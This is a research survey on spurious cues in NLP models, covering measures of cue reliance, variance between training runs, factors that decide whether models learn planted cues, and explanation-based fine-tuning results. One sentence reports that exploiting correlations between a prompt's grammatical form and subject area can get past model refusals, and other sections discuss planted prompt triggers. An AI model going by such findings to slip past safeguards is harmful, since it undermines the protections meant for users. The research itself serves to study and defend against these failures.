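Worst-group accuracy is particularly useful when a cue's presence affects a model differently from its absence. Consider two models that would both be 90% accurate without the cue. The first follows the cue on a random half of all items. The second always predicts "positive" when the cue is present and ignores its absence. Both score 70% overall, and the correlation between cue and prediction is similar, at 0.50 for the first and 0.58 for the second. But worst-group accuracy is 45% for the first and 0% for the second, which mislabels every negative item that has the cue.

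A low score for one group doesn't prove that the cue caused it, since those items may be harder. The lowest-scoring group can differ between methods, so *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) also reports minority-group accuracy, which is always measured on the group with the fewest training examples.

The groups can also be very small. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) divided an MNLI development set by its three labels and by whether a negation word was present. The hardest group, neutral items with a negation word, had only 87 items, so each item was worth more than a percentage point. Three quite different training methods had the same average score on this group, 77.01%.

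### Editing the cue out

All the measures so far compare different items, and items with the cue may differ from items without it in other ways. A more direct test is to give the model the same item twice, once with the cue and once without, and record how the prediction changes.

Ravuru and Srivastava measured reliance on ten natural cues in MNLI. GPT-4o rewrote each item to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. A program checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked the label. They then measured how far the rewrite lowered the model's probability for the label associated with the cue. They counted a cue as used if the average fall was more than 3 points and differed significantly from zero in a paired t-test at the 1% level.

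Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. Reducing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, depending on the definition of overlap. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Many of these changes would be too small to alter the predicted label, so they would not show up in the accuracy drop or the correlation.

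The only cue that neither model appeared to use was a word like "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest association with its label of any cue in the set. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That may be true, but this example is weak evidence for it. The average fall was 7.4 points, about the same as for negation words, and the test failed because there were only 27 usable pairs.

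Edits to natural text can also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that five had done so, at least on a strict reading. If a tenth of all the edits changed the label, even a model that ignored the cue would show an average shift of several points, because its answers to those items should change. A single edit can remove several cues at once, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are upper bounds for each cue.

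A control edit can show how much of the change in a model's answers comes from the act of editing. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, measures the error rate with a misleading sentence pasted onto an image, then subtracts the error rate with a true sentence pasted instead. In a separate check on two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the relevant object did.

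An experimenter can easily remove a cue they inserted without changing the rest of the text. If the cue was planted by filtering, how easily it can be removed depends on the feature. A plural noun can often be made singular, but shortening a sentence removes content, and no obvious small edit moves a text into a different semantic cluster.

The paired design also works in the other direction, by adding a cue to clean items. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds an authority's opinion in favour of a wrong option and measures

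flip rate = P(model chooses that option with the cue) − P(model chooses it without the cue).

Three small open models chose the named option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with the cue than without it. Without the cue, they chose that option about 22% of the time, partly because they favoured options near the start of the list. Reporting only the rate with the cue would therefore have overstated its effect by about 22 points. These figures aren't typical of other cues, because this one had the strongest effect of several tried in development.

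Only paired edits can detect a cue whose effects cancel out. If a cue pushes some items towards "positive" and equally many towards "negative", the correlation between the cue and the predictions may be zero even though the model uses the cue. Veitch and colleagues note more generally that a model's predictions must be statistically independent of an irrelevant factor to pass their stricter test, but that independence alone is not enough. Independence describes the test set as a whole, so it can hold even when the cue changes individual predictions.

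However, a poor model's answers can also change little after an edit. A model that gives every item the same answer, for example, shows no change at all. One remedy that Ravuru and Srivastava tried on BERT reduced the average shift in probability by 62%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Taken alone, these two results would lead to opposite conclusions about the remedy.

### Sampling error

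An accuracy *a* measured on *n* items has a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). At 80% accuracy on 500 items, the size of Ludan and colleagues' test sets, the standard error is 1.8 points. A drop is the difference between two accuracies, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is 2.5 points. The difference between two training methods' drops depends on four accuracies, so its standard error is 3.6 points. The two drops would need to differ by about 7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

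The errors aren't independent, because all four models answer the same questions, and some questions are hard for all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between models question by question, so that shared difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single accuracy. If this also holds for models trained on skewed and unskewed data, the standard error of a drop is 1.8 points, and two drops need to differ by about 5 points to be statistically distinguishable. It may not hold, because a model that follows a cue makes different mistakes from one that doesn't.

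The correlation estimates *q* more precisely than the drop does. With 500 items, the correlation's standard error is about 0.045 when the true value is near zero. Estimating *q* from the drop gives an unpaired standard error of about 0.08 if the control model is 80% accurate. For T5 on CREAK, the drop-based standard error is about 0.6, which makes the estimate useless.

Worst-group accuracy is much less precise. A test set of 500 items split into four equal groups has 125 items per group, so a group accuracy of 47% has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Picking the lowest of several noisy scores also tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy.

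### Variation between training runs

These standard errors estimate how much the result would vary if one tested the same trained model on different questions. Training the model again can also change the result. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI items stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS items that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

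Scores vary most between runs on the items where a cue gives the wrong answer, which is a serious problem for experiments with cues. A stable score on ordinary test items is therefore no reason to trust a single run on these items.

Accuracy on small commonsense datasets can vary considerably between training runs, even on ordinary items. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on COPA had a variance of 12.83 over five runs (a standard deviation of about 3.6 points). If each of the four accuracies in a comparison of two drops varied by that much, variation between runs alone would give the difference between the drops a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging each accuracy over ten runs would reduce that to 2.3 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between runs was roughly twice as large as sampling error, and treats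 retraining with a different random seed as the control condition for any comparison between methods.

Repeating only the fine-tuning may still not be enough. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on artificial data about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally good at the pretraining task, but after fine-tuning on a new task, their accuracy on combinations of cities unlike those in the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%. Repeating the fine-tuning changed the results much less, except for models near the borderline between success and failure. If language models behave the same way, ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model show how reliable a method is for that model, but not necessarily for others.

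Wichers and colleagues averaged their restaurant-review results over at least ten runs and gave standard errors. Ludan and colleagues' tables have no error bars, but some conditions appear in more than one table. For GPT-3 on e-SNLI with the cluster cue at full strength, accuracy is 70.6% in one table and 61.4% in another. With the present-tense cue, it is 76.0% in one and 85.8% in another. The correlations also differ, and for both cues the lower accuracy goes with the higher correlation, as one would expect. The figures therefore probably come from separate training runs and aren't misprints, although Ludan and colleagues don't explain the differences. The control accuracy for e-SNLI also appears as both 91.6% and 88.0%, so the average drop is about 20 points or about 17, depending on which figure is used.

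## What decides whether a model learns a planted cue?

Researchers have varied cue strength more often than any other factor, and it has the most consistent effect. Models mostly ignore a weak cue and often follow a perfect one. The strength at which they start to follow a cue depends on how easily they can detect it, what they learned in pretraining and the training method.

### Cue strength

The clearest accuracy curve comes from the SNLI experiment in which He and colleagues put a label word at the start of each hypothesis. They trained BERT and two older models, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, whose only pretrained parts were their word vectors. On ordinary SNLI, the three scored 90.8%, 85.3% and 88.0%, respectively. With the label word added, all three stayed fairly accurate until *p*, the share of training items deliberately given the true label word, passed 0.6. At *p* = 0.9 they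 had lost about 20 points, and at *p* = 1 they performed at chance. BERT was slightly more robust than the other two.

At *p* = 0.6 the marker matched the true label in 73% of training items, well below the accuracy any of the three models could reach from the sentences alone. At *p* = 0.9 it matched in 93%, which is higher than BERT's accuracy. Even then the models didn't follow the marker on every item. With three equally common labels, following a random marker on a share *q* of the test items lowers accuracy by *q*(*a* − 1/3), where *a* is the accuracy without the marker, so a 20-point loss implies that the models followed it on only 35% to 38% of items. About 37,000 training items still had a wrong marker, which presumably kept the models using the sentences.

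*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes a similar change in models that count symbols. After fine-tuning with a cue strength that was high but below 1, a model started to do well with or without the cue.

A model can learn to rely on a cue whose correlation with the label is just below 1 if the cue is sometimes missing but never wrong. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. Reviews with neither word could have either label. RoBERTa trained on the filtered reviews scored 95.7% on test reviews filtered in the same way, but 53.3% on unfiltered reviews that contained one of the words. When trained on unfiltered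 reviews, it scored 95.6% on that second test.

The same thing happened on a tiny scale in Tang and colleagues' few-shot prompts, where the trigger always predicted the correct label. Accuracy fell more when the trigger appeared in one of the eight worked examples than when it appeared in four.

### How easily the model can detect the cue

BERT learned the overlap rule from MNLI even though some training pairs contradicted it and BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge to do better. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model uses whichever feature is easier to extract, unless the training data contains enough evidence against it.

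Lovering and colleagues used a method from Voita and Titov (2020), *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, to measure how easily a feature can be extracted. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same sentences, and the sender must tell the receiver which ones contain a feature. The receiver trains a classifier on the answers so far and uses it to predict the next ones, so the sender only has to transmit what the classifier fails to predict. If the feature is easy to detect, the classifier becomes accurate after a few examples and the message is short. The feature's description length is the length of this message in bits. Lovering and colleagues divided the cue's description length by the real feature's, so a low ratio means that the real feature is much harder to extract than the cue.

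Their first experiment used a small network without pretraining and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to describe. In the easiest version, the label depended on whether the sequence contained a 1 (290 bits). In the hardest, it depended on whether the first and last numbers were equal (about 398,000 bits). At first, every training sequence had both the cue and the real feature, or neither. The team then replaced some of these sequences with counterexamples, which had the cue but not the feature. The network stopped using the cue in the easiest version when 0.1% of the sequences were counterexamples, but in the hardest version it still made errors when a large share were.

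In the second experiment, models had to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the cue was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "no" is in a position that permits "ever". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical because its negation word is in the wrong place. Lovering and colleagues started from 2,000 sentences, added counterexamples at rates from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the model classified almost everything correctly. The easier the real feature was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and the rate needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

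The models learned the real feature without any counterexamples when it was easier to extract than the cue, so a cue strength of 1 doesn't always prevent a model from learning the real feature. He and colleagues' models fell to chance at *p* = 1, probably because a label word at the start of a sentence is about as easy to detect as a feature can be, while entailment is hard to detect.

BERT and T5 learned all 20 real features almost perfectly when there was no competing cue, so lack of ability doesn't explain their failures. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the result is still correlational. They suggest first training a model on another task to make a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model uses that feature more.

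In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a different training method, reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own outputs and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had a certain feature and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the cue was the word "review" in front of the rating. GPT-2 learned to disregard the cue without counterexamples for the easiest feature, but three harder features required counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50%.

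A model could ignore the cue without learning the task. On the hardest feature, with many counterexamples, GPT-2's reward fell sharply on prompts that had both the feature and the cue. Cruz and colleagues think it may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. They also left out training runs that failed to reach a good reward on prompts with neither the feature nor the cue. Still, the results agree across two teams and two training methods, which makes extractability the best-supported factor after cue strength, at least for models of GPT-2's generation.

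### The amount of training data

None of these experiments changed the number of training items while holding cue strength constant, although Ludan and colleagues did so in their test of explanations. The experiments still suggest that the number of counterexamples matters more than the size of the dataset. MNLI has almost 393,000 training pairs, but only a few hundred contradict the overlap rule. At a cue strength of 1, there are no counterexamples, however large the dataset is.

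Rates of counterexamples are also hard to compare between datasets. A rate of 0.1% means 200 counterexamples in Lovering and colleagues' number sequences, but only two in their English sentences.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

If models use the features that are easiest to extract, pretraining should help by making linguistic features easier to extract. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) applied the description-length measure to models pretrained on different amounts of text. Description length fell mostly within the first 100 million words, though on many tasks more text seemed to make the features still easier for a classifier to extract. In Lovering and colleagues' experiment, a network with pretrained word vectors but no further pretraining could learn only 11 of the 20 real features, even without a competing cue.

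Fine-tuning can undo some of this. Chew and colleagues found that the words RoBERTa represented most similarly to "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the filtered reviews, they included "disappointing" and "flawed", as if "movie" had become a negative word.

The team then trained on the same filtered reviews while protecting the pretrained weights:

| What training could change | Accuracy, filtered test reviews | Accuracy, unfiltered reviews with a cue word |
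|---|---|---|
| All weights | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Only the final classifier | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| The classifier and some added input vectors | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The cue and the data were identical in all three rows, so the difference of almost 40 points comes from the training method. Chew and colleagues found a similar pattern in toxic comments, where the cue was the word "people". These cues are single words whose original meaning has little to do with the label. Leaving the weights unchanged would probably help less against a cue that the pretrained model already associates with an answer.

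### Cues in few-shot prompts

Tang and colleagues report that larger models rely more on triggers in the prompt, but their evidence is mixed. When they tested Meta's OPT models on film reviews with the sentence "This is a shortcut." as the trigger, the drop in accuracy grew from 21.8 points for the model with 1.3 billion parameters to 33.7 points for the one with 13 billion. On product reviews, however, it shrank from 49.8 to 34.6 points. GPT2-large, which is much smaller than OPT-13B, lost 51 points on the film reviews when the trigger was a single common word, while OPT-13B lost 21.

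The drop also depended on the trigger's position, and was largest when the trigger was at the end of the text and smallest when it was in a random place.

Those tasks were sentiment and offensive language. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied inference in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 examples from MNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. In every example, a cue and the entailment relation both matched the label. The cues were word overlap, a negation word, hypothesis length and the kind of text the premise came from. They then tested the model on 1,200 items where the cue and the entailment relation pointed to different labels. They did the same with yes-or-no questions about a passage and with toxic comments.

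The base model, Davinci, tended to follow the cue on the inference and question-answering datasets. Text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions, always favoured the intended task on both. Averaged over the three tasks, Davinci gave the intended answer 39.5% of the time and text-davinci-002 59.1%. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, so instruction training may not fully explain the difference.

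Davinci may not have made a mistake, because the labels were 0 and 1 and the prompt never named the task. "The words overlap" was therefore as good a rule as "the premise entails the hypothesis". An instruction that named the intended feature raised text-davinci-002's figure by 12.2 points but Davinci's by only 1.6. Adding examples that ruled out the cue raised both figures, by 9.4 and 12.9 points respectively.

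### Reasoning in latent tokens

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a variant called COCONUT, the model feeds internal vectors, called latent tokens, back into itself instead of writing words. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way on their MMLU questions, with most of the correct answers at option C. Accuracy on a balanced test set fell only slightly, but about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on balanced options. The model seems to have guessed C on questions it couldn't answer, which is easy to miss when looking only at accuracy.

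In their second test, they put the GPT-4o passages before questions from HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions that require several facts. In training, the passage always related to the correct answer. On test questions with such a passage, accuracy approached 100%. It was 13% without a passage and almost zero when the passage related to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages got slightly more than 60% in all three conditions, so the model trained with them had learned to rely on the cue in place of an ability that the same base model could have kept.

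Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the latent tokens. They begin training with written reasoning and introduce latent tokens from the second pass through the data on. When the passage related to a wrong answer, the share of errors caused by the passage rose from 20% after the first pass to nearly 100% after the second. By then, however, the model had also trained longer on a perfect cue. They did not train a comparison model on written reasoning for the same number of passes, so the experiment doesn't show that latent reasoning is more prone to these errors than written reasoning.

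### Agents that choose tools

Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on their 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer, regardless of which tools it used. They added a cue to all the factual questions, for which web search is useful, and then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the cue. Each row below is a separate training run.

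| Cue on the factual questions | Tool it suggests | Rise in searches, DeepMath (points) | Rise in searches, GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source line naming a web index | Search | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| A request to put the answer in tags | Search, loosely | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | Search | +7.7 | +20.1 |
| The header of a Python notebook cell | Code | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| "[CODE]" | Code | +0.1 | 0.0 |
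| The first line of a Python script | Code | +0.4 | +0.3 |

The model trained on problems from DeepMath, and not on GSM8K, a set of simpler school problems. With the web-index line, searches on GSM8K rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The model mostly searched unnecessarily and still solved the problem, so the usual measure for planted cues, a drop in accuracy, would hardly have shown the change in behavior.

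Extractability alone can't explain the results in the table. "[REFERENCE]" and "[CODE]" are each a single bracketed word at the start of a question, so they should be about equally easy to detect, but only "[REFERENCE]" changed the model's behaviour. A cue apparently has more effect if its meaning already fits the response.

Yang and colleagues also tied cues to the mathematics problems, but none clearly increased needless Python calls on factual questions. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. The researchers conclude that a model learns a cue only once it has learned to use the tool well.

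That can't be a general rule about cues. When Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned BART on ComVE, it followed the cue most of the time although it had barely learned the task. The training signal may explain the difference. In ordinary fine-tuning, predicting the label from the cue immediately reduces the error. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, searching in response to a cue earns a reward only if it leads to correct answers.

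They also varied how many of the training questions with the answer-tag cue were factual:

| Share of cued questions that were factual | Rise in searches, DeepMath (points) | Rise in searches, GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

If half of all the questions had the cue, 80% corresponds to a strength of 0.6 and 70% to 0.4. The match with He and colleagues' 0.6 is weak evidence of a shared threshold, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect and Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that there is no universal threshold. Yang and colleagues ran each condition with only one random seed, so the sharp step between 70% and 80% could be partly chance. The evidence on the roles of meaning and of skill with the tool comes only from their study.

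### Are stronger models less susceptible?

The recent training experiments with planted cues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. For larger models, the best evidence comes from natural cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) removed all the nouns from inference items and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on intact MNLI items and kept 70% of its margin over chance, or about 72% accuracy, when the nouns were removed.

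The experiments covered eight large language models without further training, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa for comparison. Except for Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, the models kept 36% to 72% of their margin on MNLI. They kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, which has fewer cues because its writers had tried to fool strong models. Size made little difference. OLMo 3 7B kept 68% on MNLI, almost the same as the version with more than four times as many parameters.

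The models could have memorised MNLI, so the team made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. All eight models handled the removal of nouns better on items in MNLI's style than on items written to avoid its cues. When the team removed the function words that carry many of those cues, such as negations, the advantage reversed. This is good evidence that current models can use the old cues, but weaker evidence that they depend on them when they see the whole sentence, because a model without the nouns has little else to use.

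*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that recent language models rely on a newer kind of cue, the link between a prompt's grammatical form and its subject area. Exploiting these links can get past a model's refusals. The explanation is speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because nobody outside OpenAI and Meta knows whether the models' training data contained the correlation.

Stronger models therefore seem less susceptible to some cues, but not to cues in general. Better pretraining makes the real task easier to learn, so crude markers have less of an advantage. However, a more capable model can also detect subtler cues, such as a related passage or a tag that hints at a tool.

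Reasoning before answering might change this. Grok 4.7 kept 43% of its margin on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap than most other models had. But the test covered only 400 items per task, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis couldn't correct Grok's scores for its tendency to favour one answer when the input is damaged. That correction can be large. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure on MNLI from 22% to 49%. Mistral Large 3, the only other language model without the correction, also had a fairly small gap, at 36% and 23%, so Grok's small gap may be partly due to the scoring.

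## Does fine-tuning with explanations reduce reliance on planted cues?

In 2023, Ludan and colleagues found that GPT-3 Davinci followed planted cues less often when it was fine-tuned to write an explanation before answering. Averaged over four tasks and four cues, training on skewed data lowered its accuracy by 12.8 points when it learned only the labels, and by 4.7 points when it also learned explanations. But most of the benefit came from two of the tasks, and explanations made the smallest models much worse at the tasks themselves. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer model.

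### How the experiment worked

In standard fine-tuning, the model reads a claim, for example that the crack in the Liberty Bell sets it apart from other famous bells, and learns to output "True". In explanation-based fine-tuning, it reads the same claim and learns to output a human-written explanation, "The Liberty Bell is famous for having a large crack in its side", followed by "True". At test time, the model has to write its own explanation.

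The team compared the two methods on CREAK, ComVE, e-SNLI and SBIC, using 1,000 training items and four main cues at full strength: long input, present tense, plural noun and semantic cluster. Each task also had a control, so testing both methods required 40 conditions for Davinci alone. The team then repeated the comparison with three smaller GPT-3 models (Ada, Babbage and Curie), Meta's OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, T5-base and BART-base.

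Ludan and colleagues reasoned that explanations would direct the model towards features that people consider relevant. One can make this more precise by writing *x* for the input, *e* for the explanation and *y* for the label. Standard fine-tuning teaches the model *P*(*y* | *x*), and in a skewed set the cue alone is enough to get that right. Explanation-based fine-tuning teaches it

*P*(*e*, *y* | *x*) = *P*(*e* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *e*).

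When a model is fine-tuned with explanations, most of the words it learns to predict belong to the explanation, and a cue such as a plural noun in the claim hardly helps it predict a sentence about the Liberty Bell. Once the explanation is there, the model can often infer the label from it, so the cue is less useful.

Fine-tuning with explanations doesn't require the experimenter to know the cue, but it needs an explanation for every training item and costs a little more. Fine-tuning a GPT-3 model on 1,000 examples cost about $5 with labels alone and $7 with explanations.

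### Results for GPT-3 Davinci

Each cell below gives the figure for labels only, then the figure for explanations and labels. The drops and correlations are averages over the four cues. The third column converts the drops into the share of test items on which the model followed the cue.

| Task | Accuracy, unskewed training | Accuracy drop (points) | Share of items on which it followed the cue | Prediction-cue correlation |
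|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0% → 95.6% | −5.1 → −3.9 | 11% → 9% | 0.140 → 0.095 |
| CREAK | 84.2% → 85.0% | −15.1 → −6.0 | 44% → 17% | 0.540 → 0.232 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% → 89.2% | −20.3 → −4.9 | 49% → 12% | 0.494 → 0.179 |
| SBIC | 79.0% → 75.0% | −11.2 → −4.7 | 37% → 17% | 0.372 → 0.287 |

On e-SNLI and CREAK, fine-tuning with explanations reduced the model's reliance on the cue by well over half, whichever measure is used. On ComVE, the model relied little on the cue to begin with.

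The SBIC row shows the drops printed in the paper, but the results for the individual cues average −10.6 and −4.2, and the shares in the table are based on those figures. The discrepancy in the correlations is larger. Ludan and colleagues report an average of 0.161 with explanations, but their four individual correlations average 0.287. By the second average, explanations lowered the correlation on SBIC by about 0.085, less than half of the 0.202 they report.

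The drop in accuracy can shrink because accuracy after skewed training rises or because the control model gets worse. Higher accuracy after skewed training accounts for 13.0 of the 15.4 points of improvement on e-SNLI and all of the improvement on CREAK. On SBIC, however, 4.0 of about 6.4 points come from control accuracy falling from 79.0% to 75.0%. On ComVE, accuracy after skewed training was 0.2 points lower with explanations, so the smaller drop is entirely due to a weaker control. The evidence that explanations help is therefore strong for e-SNLI and CREAK, weak for SBIC and absent for ComVE.

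When no cue was planted, fine-tuning with explanations lowered Davinci's accuracy by 1.75 points on average. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the model learns to choose labels less well because each update to its weights must also train it to write explanations.

### Results by cue

Averaging over the tasks shows which cues explanations worked against:

| Cue | Accuracy drop (points) | Prediction-cue correlation |
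|---|---|---|
| Long input | −20.0 → −11.4 | 0.55 → 0.35 |
| Semantic cluster | −14.0 → −3.9 | 0.47 → 0.24 |
| Plural noun | −10.0 → −1.8 | 0.28 → 0.10 |
| Present tense | −7.3 → −1.9 | 0.24 → 0.10 |

The cluster result is the most encouraging for practical use because that cue is hard to notice. On e-SNLI, the model trained with explanations scored 89.2% whether or not its training set contained the cluster cue. The model trained on labels alone fell from 91.6% to 70.6% when the cue was present.

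Davinci relied on length more than any other cue, and the effect of explanations on this reliance varied widely across datasets. On CREAK, explanations raised accuracy after skewed training from 60.4% to 80.2%, the largest gain in the main experiment. On e-SNLI, the model still lost 13 points with explanations. On SBIC, accuracy rose only from 50.4% to 53.4%, barely above chance, and the correlation stayed at 0.67.

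The form of the SBIC explanations may be part of the reason. In the paper's examples, the explanation of an offensive post begins "This post implies that", while the explanation of a harmless post states that the post doesn't imply anything offensive. If most of the explanations follow this pattern, the model can use the cue to choose between the two openings as easily as to choose a label. Because the explanation comes before the label, the choice of opening would already determine the label.

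### When explanations do not pay

Explanations led to both a smaller drop and a lower correlation for 14 of the 16 combinations of task and cue. But in four combinations, the model trained on labels alone was still more accurate after skewed training. Three were on ComVE, and the fourth was the present-tense cue on SBIC.

After standard fine-tuning, the correlation between cue and prediction averaged 0.470 in the twelve cases where fine-tuning with explanations did better, and 0.128 in the four where it did not. Ludan and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when the model already relies heavily on the cue. This is plausible, since a model that ignores the cue has nothing to gain from explanations but still has to learn to produce them. The comparison probably overstates the pattern, however, because a standard run that happens to follow the cue unusually closely both raises the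 correlation and makes explanations look better.

The cost also sets a minimum level of reliance below which explanations can't pay. Let *a*₁ be the control accuracy with labels only and *a*₂ the control accuracy with explanations. Even if explanations removed all reliance on the cue, they would raise accuracy after skewed training only if the standard model followed the cue on more than a share

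(*a*₁ − *a*₂) / (*a*₁ − 0.5)

of the items. For Davinci this comes to 6% on e-SNLI and 14% on SBIC. For Ada on ComVE, where explanations lowered control accuracy from 79.2% to 52.4%, it is 92%.

Cue strength matters because it determines how much the standard model relies on the cue. The team varied the strength of the cluster cue on e-SNLI, and did so with both 1,000 and 4,000 training items:

| Cue strength | Accuracy, 1,000 items | Correlation, 1,000 items | Accuracy, 4,000 items | Correlation, 4,000 items |
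|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4% → 86.8% | 0.04 → 0.10 | 94.4% → 89.8% | 0.02 → 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 85.8% → 82.8% | 0.21 → 0.15 | 90.8% → 90.6% | 0.16 → 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 84.2% → 87.0% | 0.27 → 0.11 | 88.4% → 89.8% | 0.23 → 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 81.0% → 86.8% | 0.37 → 0.13 | 83.2% → 91.0% | 0.34 → 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 61.4% → 79.8% | 0.77 → 0.24 | 58.8% → 87.6% | 0.84 → 0.23 |

Ludan and colleagues write that fine-tuning with explanations starts to outperform fine-tuning without them above a cue strength of 0.8, but their own results show it already doing better at 0.8. The crossover is between 0.6 and 0.8. Its exact position is uncertain because the differences on either side are about 3 points, which could be sampling error with 500 test items. The 18-point gap at full strength is too large to be sampling error.

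At a cue strength of 0.6 with 1,000 items, the model trained with explanations relied on the cue less but gave more wrong answers, because the explanations introduced more mistakes of other kinds than the cue-related mistakes they prevented.

A cue of strength 0.8 gives the right answer on 90% of the training items, and few natural cues are that reliable across a whole dataset. Even classifiers that see only the hypothesis, and can use every cue in it at once, reach only about 70% accuracy on SNLI. The main experiment therefore tested explanations under the conditions that favour them most. Ludan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing several weak cues together instead of one strong one.

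### Smaller models

The next table averages each model's results over all four tasks and the four main cues.

| Model | Accuracy, unskewed training | Accuracy, skewed training | Prediction-cue correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 68.7% → 47.8% | 55.4% → 49.2% | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| T5-base | 71.9% → 53.0% | 62.0% → 49.7% | 0.49 → 0.31 |
| OPT 1.3B | 79.1% → 73.7% | 61.7% → 62.2% | 0.49 → 0.30 |
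| GPT-3 Ada | 79.7% → 66.5% | 56.0% → 57.8% | 0.73 → 0.61 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 83.2% → 76.8% | 58.7% → 63.8% | 0.68 → 0.51 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 86.4% → 81.3% | 64.6% → 73.0% | 0.56 → 0.33 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 88.0% → 86.2% | 75.2% → 81.5% | 0.39 → 0.20 |

The correlation fell for every model, but for BART and T5 this is not an improvement, because with explanations both performed at about chance even after unskewed training. On e-SNLI, BART's control accuracy fell from 85.6% to 46.2% with explanations, so its drop from skewed training shrank from 30.6 points to 2.1.

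Some of these scores are too low to be explained by random guessing. T5 scored 41.4% on CREAK after unskewed training with explanations, nearly four standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps some of its outputs ended without a usable label and were counted as wrong. If so, the correlations for these models are also hard to interpret.

Ludan and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, because they write better explanations. The gain in accuracy after skewed training does rise from 1.8 points for Ada to 5.1 for Babbage and 8.4 for Curie, but it is only 6.3 for Davinci. Davinci followed the cues less without explanations, so it had less accuracy to recover. The paper says that Curie gets 95% of Davinci's gain, but in its tables Curie gains more. When the training data has no planted cue, explanations reduce accuracy, and this loss shrinks steadily with size across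 the GPT-3 series, from 13.2 points for Ada to 1.75 for Davinci.

OPT gained half a point on average, but the effect varied by benchmark. Explanations raised its accuracy after skewed training by 6.8 points on ComVE and lowered it by 4.3 on e-SNLI. For some of OPT's runs, the team also used different learning rates and numbers of training passes with explanations than without, so explanations were not the only difference between the two conditions.

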